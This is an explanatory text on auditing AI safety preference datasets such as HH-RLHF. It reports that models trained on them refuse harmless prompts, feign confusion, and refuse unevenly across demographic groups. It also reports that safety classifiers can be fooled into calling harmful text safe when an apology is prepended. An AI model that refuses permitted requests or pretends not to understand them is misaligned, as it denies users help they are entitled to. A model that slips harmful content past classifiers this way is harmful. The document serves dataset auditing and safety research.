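Most developers keep their preference data private, but anyone can read a public dataset and check whether it matches its description. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues did this for HH-RLHF in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), which they believe was the first outside audit of a preference dataset.

### What the "harmless" responses in HH-RLHF contain

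In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, "chosen" only means that a worker found the other response more harmful. To see what the chosen responses were like on their own, Chehbouni and colleagues read a random tenth of them, about 4,200, and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Share | What the response does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and offers advice |
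| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Avoids harm only because the model fails, for example by repeating the request or not understanding it |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion |

In one pair, a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man. The rejected response suggests accusing the man of another killing. The chosen response asks whether the detective has other homeless friends to pick from.

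So only about one in eight chosen responses is something a developer would want a model to copy. This matters most when training begins with SFT on the chosen responses, as it often does, because SFT trains the model to imitate them regardless of which responses were rejected.

Some of the prompts weren't harmful either. Bai and colleagues gave the workers no definition of harm, and a few "attacks" were questions such as whether time only flows forward, or what the model would write with alphabet soup. If the chosen reply to such a question is evasive, training on the pair teaches a model to dodge harmless questions. The dataset has no label that separates these prompts from requests about violent crime.

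The three shares are more reliable than the individual labels. Each conversation had only one reader, always an author of the paper. When the team labelled 400 conversations a second time, the totals barely moved, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.50. With these shares, that means the two labels matched in roughly 70% of the conversations. (The second set of counts adds up to 413, so at least one of the published figures is wrong.)

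An audit that checked only the rankings would have missed most of these problems. In *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo reviewed 2,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and disagreed with the ranking in only 18 (0.9%), but it found that the chosen responses were often dishonest or potentially harmful. The 0.9% is probably too low, because the prompt included which response people had chosen.

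### Safe and unsafe responses in two datasets

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label both responses in every pair from PKU-SafeRLHF and the single-turn conversations in HH-RLHF, to get pairs in which a safe response is preferred to an unsafe one.

| Dataset | Pairs | Chosen response is unsafe | Rejected response is safe | Safe response beats unsafe one |
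|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 43,452 | 82.2% | 2.1% | 16.0% |
| HH-RLHF, single-turn | 49,388 | 6.6% | 87.2% | 8.0% |

These figures imply that at least 80% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs compare two unsafe responses, and at least 80% of the HH-RLHF pairs compare two safe ones. Neither kind of pair directly teaches a model to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones.

For HH-RLHF, this is mostly not a fault, because the single-turn subset has more pairs than the entire harmlessness part and so must include helpfulness pairs, where both responses should be safe. That may also be why only 6.6% of the subset's chosen responses were unsafe, while Chehbouni and colleagues found 43.7% harmful in the harmlessness part. The subset also leaves out longer conversations, which tended to get worse as they went on.

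One of the pairs looks like a plain mistake. A user asked for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, and the worker preferred "Sure, what's your question?" to a polite refusal. Kumar and colleagues explain this by saying that "rejected" in HH-RLHF means less helpful, not less safe. But the same question appears among the hostile prompts that Chehbouni and colleagues list, so the pair probably comes from the harmlessness part of the dataset, where workers judged harm.

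### What models learned from HH-RLHF

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three older base models on HH-RLHF, first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO ($\beta=0.1$). They picked older models because these had not gone through extensive safety training, so any refusals should come from the dataset.

The researchers compared three versions of the data: the helpfulness part alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset minus conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 terms for groups of people, such as "Muslim" or "young". Each cell gives the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts, then the rate on its unsafe ones.

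| Model | Helpfulness part only | Full dataset | Without group terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1%, 0.1% | 33.7%, 61.2% | 23.2%, 49.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.1%, 1.4% | 16.0%, 44.2% | 17.2%, 39.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.1%, 1.0% | 26.0%, 62.5% | 21.4%, 59.3% |

The harmlessness part makes up only about a quarter of the full dataset, but almost all the refusals came from adding it.

Many of these refusals were claims of confusion. When someone asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full dataset responded with an apology, a claim that it didn't understand and a request to rephrase. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's responses after training on the full dataset, and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness part. The models had evidently copied the failed replies that make up 44.5% of the sample.

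Chehbouni and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases in responses of at most 50 tokens. The increase is far too large for this method's weaknesses to explain, but the exact rates are doubtful. Current models also start with much better comprehension and usually already refuse some requests, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much HH-RLHF would change them.

### Uneven refusals across groups

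Terms for groups are unevenly distributed between the two parts of HH-RLHF. "Old", "American" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness part, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" in the harmlessness part. To test whether this affected refusals, Chehbouni and colleagues took 25 safe XSTest prompts about absurd forms of discrimination and inserted each of 50 group terms into each prompt. Only the term changed within each prompt, so any difference in refusals must come from the term.

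GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people. It refused 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older". Across all the terms, the refusal rates roughly followed the terms' distribution in the data.

Removing the conversations that mention groups, about 4% of the training data, lowered refusals for almost every term. On XSTest as a whole, though, the models did not clearly get better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. GPT-2's refusals fell by 11 points on safe prompts and 12 on unsafe ones. Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts and fewer unsafe ones. Only OPT improved, and only slightly. The filter deletes friendly mentions of a group along with hostile ones, and the researchers say they did not intend it as an improvement. Adding harmless questions about the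 same groups, with helpful answers, would probably work better, judging by the experiments with lookalikes.

### Which responses the labels reward

Reading conversations by hand is slow, and readers mostly find what they were looking for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic method for finding which features of a response make it more likely to be preferred.

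An embedding model first turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then breaks each difference down into a few of 32 possible features. A language model describes every feature in words, and another model checks the description against 300 further pairs. The last step estimates how each feature affects the label:

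$$P(\text{first response wins})=\sigma(a+b_j z_j+c\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ the first response has than the second, and $\ell$ is the difference in their lengths. The numbers $a$, $b_j$ and $c$ come from fitting the equation to the data. Including length matters because people often prefer longer responses, and refusals tend to be short.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The table lists features related to refusal in five of them. The change in win rate compares how often a response wins when it has the feature with how often it wins when its rival has the feature.

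| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site) | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points | 27% |
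| PRISM (conversations about values and contested topics) | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points | 20% |
| Tulu 3 (a broad mixture of preference data) | Fulfils a request that breaks content guidelines | +10 points | 15% |

If the two cases are symmetrical, a drop of 31 points means that a refusal on LMArena wins only about 35% of the time. When the researchers read the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, they found mostly correct refusals of toxic requests rather than needless ones, and voters had overwhelmingly preferred the unsafe alternative.

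A developer who merges LMArena votes with PKU-SafeRLHF therefore gets many conflicting pairs. The share of labels that favour refusal on harmful prompts would depend mainly on how many pairs each dataset contributed.

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena data, and it ranked the right response first in only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. They then corrected a small part of the data by reversing the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects. This score doesn't show how the new reward model ranks refusals of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, so a developer who tried this would need to test those separately.

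The method examines responses but not prompts, so the same feature covers refusing a request for bomb-making instructions and refusing a question about bath bombs. People have to read examples to tell which kind of refusal a dataset contains. The features also explain some datasets much better than others, capturing 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A feature that predicts which response won may not be the reason it won, but a model can still learn from the correlation.

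The first steps of the method don't use the labels, so before paying annotators, a developer can run them to find out whether a model could learn anything about refusal from a dataset. PRISM sampled responses from 21 models, and the two responses in a pair often differed in whether they engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, another dataset about values, one model wrote four answers meant to reflect diverse values, and none of the features that Movva and colleagues found there concerns refusal. Pairs like those in Community Alignment contain no direct comparison of refusing with answering, however carefully people label them.

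### Refusal phrases in safety-classifier data

Safety classifiers, which label text as harmful or harmless, can learn to use refusal phrases as a shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited two datasets used to train such classifiers. Both datasets have separate labels for whether a response refuses and whether it is harmful.

| Dataset | Responses to harmful prompts | Refusals among them | Refusals with a "harmful" label |
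|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 21,286 | 10,651 | 0 |
| GR-Train | 43,074 | 19,750 | 114 |

Most refusals are harmless, so a strong link between refusals and the harmless label is correct. But a response can also apologise and then give the dangerous instructions, and these datasets contain almost no such examples. When Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to harmful responses, classifiers trained on these datasets often relabelled them harmless, while those trained on Aegis2 rarely did. Aegis2 has more varied safe responses, including 5,200 synthetic ones that offer other help, explain the danger or redirect the conversation.

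The imbalance probably arises because people who build such datasets often collect harmless responses from models that refuse and harmful ones from models without safety training, so a response's source and wording both match its label. Preference pairs built the same way would have the same defect, and a reward model trained on them could learn to reward the apology itself.

Auditors who use such a classifier to sort preference data may count a harmful response as a safe refusal because it begins with "I'm sorry".

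### Counting refusals by prompt and outcome

An audit of refusal should start by measuring, for each type of prompt, how often a refusal is rated above an answer and how often it is rated below one. The clearest reason to measure both is an OpenAI model that refused every harmless test prompt, since its training data had too few low-rated refusals on prompts it should have answered.

The table shows the counts for an invented dataset of 10,000 pairs. "Disputed" prompts are those on which reasonable people disagree.

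| Prompt type | Refusal beats answer | Answer beats refusal | Two refusals | Two answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 700 | 60 | 240 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Lookalike | 90 | 260 | 30 | 120 | 500 |
| Disputed | 110 | 90 | 20 | 80 | 300 |
| Ordinary | 40 | 160 | 0 | 7,800 | 8,000 |
| All | 940 | 570 | 290 | 8,200 | 10,000 |

A refusal is the chosen response in 1,230 pairs (12.3%), including the 290 pairs with two refusals. In the 1,510 pairs that compare a refusal with an answer, the refusal is chosen 62% of the time. The split by prompt type looks sensible, with refusals chosen in 92% of these comparisons on harmful prompts, 26% on lookalikes and 20% on ordinary prompts, though the overall rate alone might look like a bias towards caution.

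A model will usually have to sort the data, and people should check its accuracy separately for each type of prompt and response. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a classifier on their own labels, and it correctly identified 81% of the harmful responses and 79% of the unhelpful ones, but only 52% of the acceptable ones. So it was worst at recognising the proper refusals that an audit most needs to count. Small error rates also matter when one type of prompt is much more common than another. If a classifier mistook 2% of the 8,000 ordinary prompts for lookalikes, it would add 160 false lookalikes to the 500 real ones.

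### Coverage by topic, group and language

An audit should then break the counts down by topic, because the poisoning studies showed that a few labels can change a model's behaviour on one topic while barely affecting its average scores. Here are the same comparisons between a refusal and an answer in the invented dataset, grouped by topic.

| Topic | Harmful prompts where the refusal wins | Lookalikes where the refusal wins |
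|---|---|---|
| Violence | 300 of 320 (94%) | 22 of 220 (10%) |
| Computer security | 190 of 210 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Drugs and medicines | 120 of 130 (92%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Self-harm | 90 of 100 (90%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

The 26% figure for all lookalikes looks acceptable mostly because of the questions about violence. On harmless questions about drugs, the labels favour refusal by 34 to 6. Even a model that could perfectly tell harmless drug questions from harmful ones would learn from these labels to refuse the harmless ones.

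The right correction depends on whether those labels are mistakes. If they are, reversing 30 of them would bring the share down to 10%, the same as for violence. Leaving them in place and adding lookalike pairs in which the answer wins would take 300 new pairs to reach the same share, and the dataset would contain conflicting labels. Someone has to read the ten self-harm labels, because some may be right if the winning response declined to answer but offered real support.

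An audit should count the pairs about each group of people separately, because GPT-2 refused so unevenly across groups after training on HH-RLHF. Most datasets will have too few pairs about any one group for a reliable percentage. The auditor can at least list the groups that appear only in harmful prompts, then test the trained model with prompts that differ only in the name of the group, like those of Chehbouni and colleagues.

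The same applies to languages and ways of writing them. In the Arabic study, training on formal Arabic protected much less well against Arabic requests typed in Latin letters. Public audits offer little help here because Movva and colleagues removed all non-English prompts and the HH-RLHF audit concerns an English dataset. A developer with users in several languages should make a separate table for each language, including informal spelling, and should not assume that translated lookalikes still resemble harmful requests. The Python question, for example, works only in a language that uses the same verb for ending a program and killing a person.

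### How many pairs to read

A random sample is a poor way to find small problems. If a fraction $s$ of a large dataset has some fault, the probability that a random sample of $n$ pairs includes at least one faulty pair is

$$P=1-(1-s)^n$$

| Share of faulty pairs | 300 pairs read | 1,000 pairs read | 3,000 pairs read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.4% | 70% | 98% | over 99% |
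| 0.1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

In the invented dataset, the 40 drug lookalikes are 0.4% of all pairs and the 10 self-harm lookalikes are 0.1%. Someone who read 300 random pairs would have about a 70% chance of seeing at least one drug lookalike and a 26% chance of seeing at least one self-harm lookalike.

Seeing one drug lookalike is also not enough to notice a pattern, because a single pair in which a refusal beats an answer looks like an ordinary labelling error. A sample of 300 would contain 1.2 drug lookalikes on average, and a reader would have to read about half of the dataset to see 20.

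Searching first and then sampling is much more efficient. The auditor can group prompts by topic, using keywords or embeddings, and read a fixed number of pairs from each group. Fifty pairs from one topic give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points if the true share is 80%, which is enough to tell 80% from 20%. This method overrepresents small topics, so any estimate for the whole dataset has to weight each topic by its real size.

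A keyword search finds only the topics an auditor thought to look for. The features that Movva and colleagues extract can reveal others, since anyone can sort the preference pairs by a feature and read the highest-ranked ones. A modest random sample is still worth reading because it may reveal problems that both methods miss.

### What the chosen refusals contain

HH-RLHF is the reason to read chosen refusals as well as count them. A useful set of categories would separate:

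- refusals that explain the problem or offer safe help,
- stock statements with no explanation,
- claims not to understand the request,
- responses that apologise and then comply,
- harmful responses that won only because the alternative was worse.

These responses teach different things. In the SFT experiments on wording, stock statements caused more over-refusal than explanations did. Claims of confusion can teach a model to misunderstand plain questions. Rewarding a response that apologises and then complies reinforces the behaviour the label was meant to discourage.

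Suppose an auditor reads 200 of the 940 refusals preferred over an answer in the invented dataset and finds that 40 claim not to understand the request. The best estimate is then that about 190 of the 940 pairs reward pretending not to understand. A developer could replace those responses without changing any labels, and the table of counts would stay the same.

An audit should check the rejected responses just as carefully. If the two responses in a pair are nearly identical, as they often are in HH-RLHF, the label carries little information, and Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of very similar responses can make a model refuse less. An embedding model can measure the similarity of every pair in a few hours, so there is little reason to check only a sample.

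### Opposite labels and second opinions

An auditor can also search for nearly identical prompts with opposite labels, where a refusal is preferred for one and an answer for the other. When the prompts are identical, opposite labels conflict unless the responses differ in quality. For instance, a good refusal may rightly be preferred to a reckless answer but not to a careful one.

A person needs to review similar but not identical prompts with opposite labels, because both labels may be correct. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by a few words and should have opposite labels. Pairs like these are among the most useful in the dataset because they teach a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording. A script that removed every near-duplicate with an opposite label would delete them.

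To find out whether a conflict is a mistake, a second person should label the pair without knowing the first label. Kumar and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, in a similar way. Two of them labelled 200 of their models' responses without seeing the judge's labels. They called 112 unsafe, while GPT-4o-mini had called 100 unsafe, which suggests that it was slightly too lenient. But two sets of labels can have similar totals and still disagree on individual items, as the second labelling of HH-RLHF showed, so an audit should report how often the two labels matched for each type of prompt.

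The rate of disagreement helps to separate noise from a real pattern. Suppose that refusals ought to win 10% of the comparisons on harmless drug questions, and that annotators pick the wrong response 10% of the time. The observed share would be

$$0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1=0.18$$

or 18%. Random error of that size cannot produce 85%. The likelier causes are a misleading instruction, a biased group of annotators or a deliberate policy that nobody recorded.

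When a model labels the data, dataset builders can store its intermediate answers, as Lyu and Rahmani did. An auditor can then recompute each label from those answers, but the label may still be wrong.

### Repeated phrases and single sources

Given the classifier data, an audit could count how often each common opening wins. Suppose 800 of the 940 winning refusals in the invented dataset start with "I'm sorry, but I can't", while only 90 of the 570 losing ones do. Refusals in general win 62% of their comparisons with answers, but refusals with this opening win 90%. A model could then lower its loss by favouring the phrase on any prompt, even though the dataset contains hundreds of rejected refusals.

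Adding more rejected refusals would not help much if their wording differed from that of the chosen refusals. Rejected refusals of harmless lookalike prompts should use the same openings as chosen refusals of harmful prompts, so that only the request can explain which response was chosen. Varying the chosen refusals more, as in Aegis2, would also weaken the link between a refusal's wording and its being chosen.

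Sources can create the same kind of shortcut. An auditor should count how often refusals beat answers for each dataset, project, annotator and response-writing model, because differences between sources can cancel out in the total. LMArena's users and PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators have nearly opposite preferences about harmful requests, so a mixture of the two could show an even split even though neither group is evenly split.

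It also helps to repeat the counts with each source left out in turn. If 36 of the 40 drug lookalikes came from a single project in which workers tried to provoke bad answers, removing that project would leave four. The developer would then know where the refusals came from and that the rest of the dataset could not correct them. This check requires a record of where each pair came from, so developers should keep that record when they merge datasets.

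### A small training run

An auditor cannot predict from counts alone how strongly a model will respond to the data. The tables for HH-RLHF could have shown in advance that some groups appear mostly in hostile conversations, but not how often GPT-2 would refuse safe prompts about those groups. The final check is therefore to train a small model on the data and measure how often it refuses harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones.

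The most informative comparison changes only the suspected fault. For the invented dataset, a developer could train one model on the original labels and another with the doubtful drug labels reversed. The developer would need to test both on new harmless and harmful questions about drugs, because a general benchmark has too few to show a change. With 200 harmless questions and a true refusal rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

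Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. If the results of single runs have a standard deviation of $d$, the difference between two averages of $k$ runs has a standard error of about

$$d\sqrt{2/k}$$

Kumar and colleagues trained every model three times, and their results show how much $d$ can vary. After ordinary DPO, Yi-1.5-9B refused an average of 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. For Qwen3-8B trained with their own method, the success rate of one jailbreak attack averaged 13.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. With three runs per version, the standard error would be 0.5 points for the refusal rate and 4.7 for the attack success rate. A change of 5 points would therefore be obvious in the refusal rate but indistinguishable from chance in the attack success rate. Refusal rates close to zero have little room to vary, so the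 standard deviation may be larger than 0.6 points for a more cautious model.

The starting model affects what the training run can reveal. Kumar and colleagues started from models with their built-in refusals already removed, and trained them only on pairs in which a safe response beats an unsafe one. On average, none of these models refused more than 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, although the researchers had not deliberately added answered lookalikes. The models in the HH-RLHF audit refused 16–34% after training on the full dataset. Cleaner data may not explain this gap, because the two studies also differ in the age of the models, the training method and how they counted refusals.

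A problem can also look worse in a small model than in a large one, as Meta's comparison of two sizes of Llama 3 suggests. A developer who plans to train a large model should therefore use the small run to compare versions of the data, then repeat the most important comparison at a larger size before choosing a final mix.
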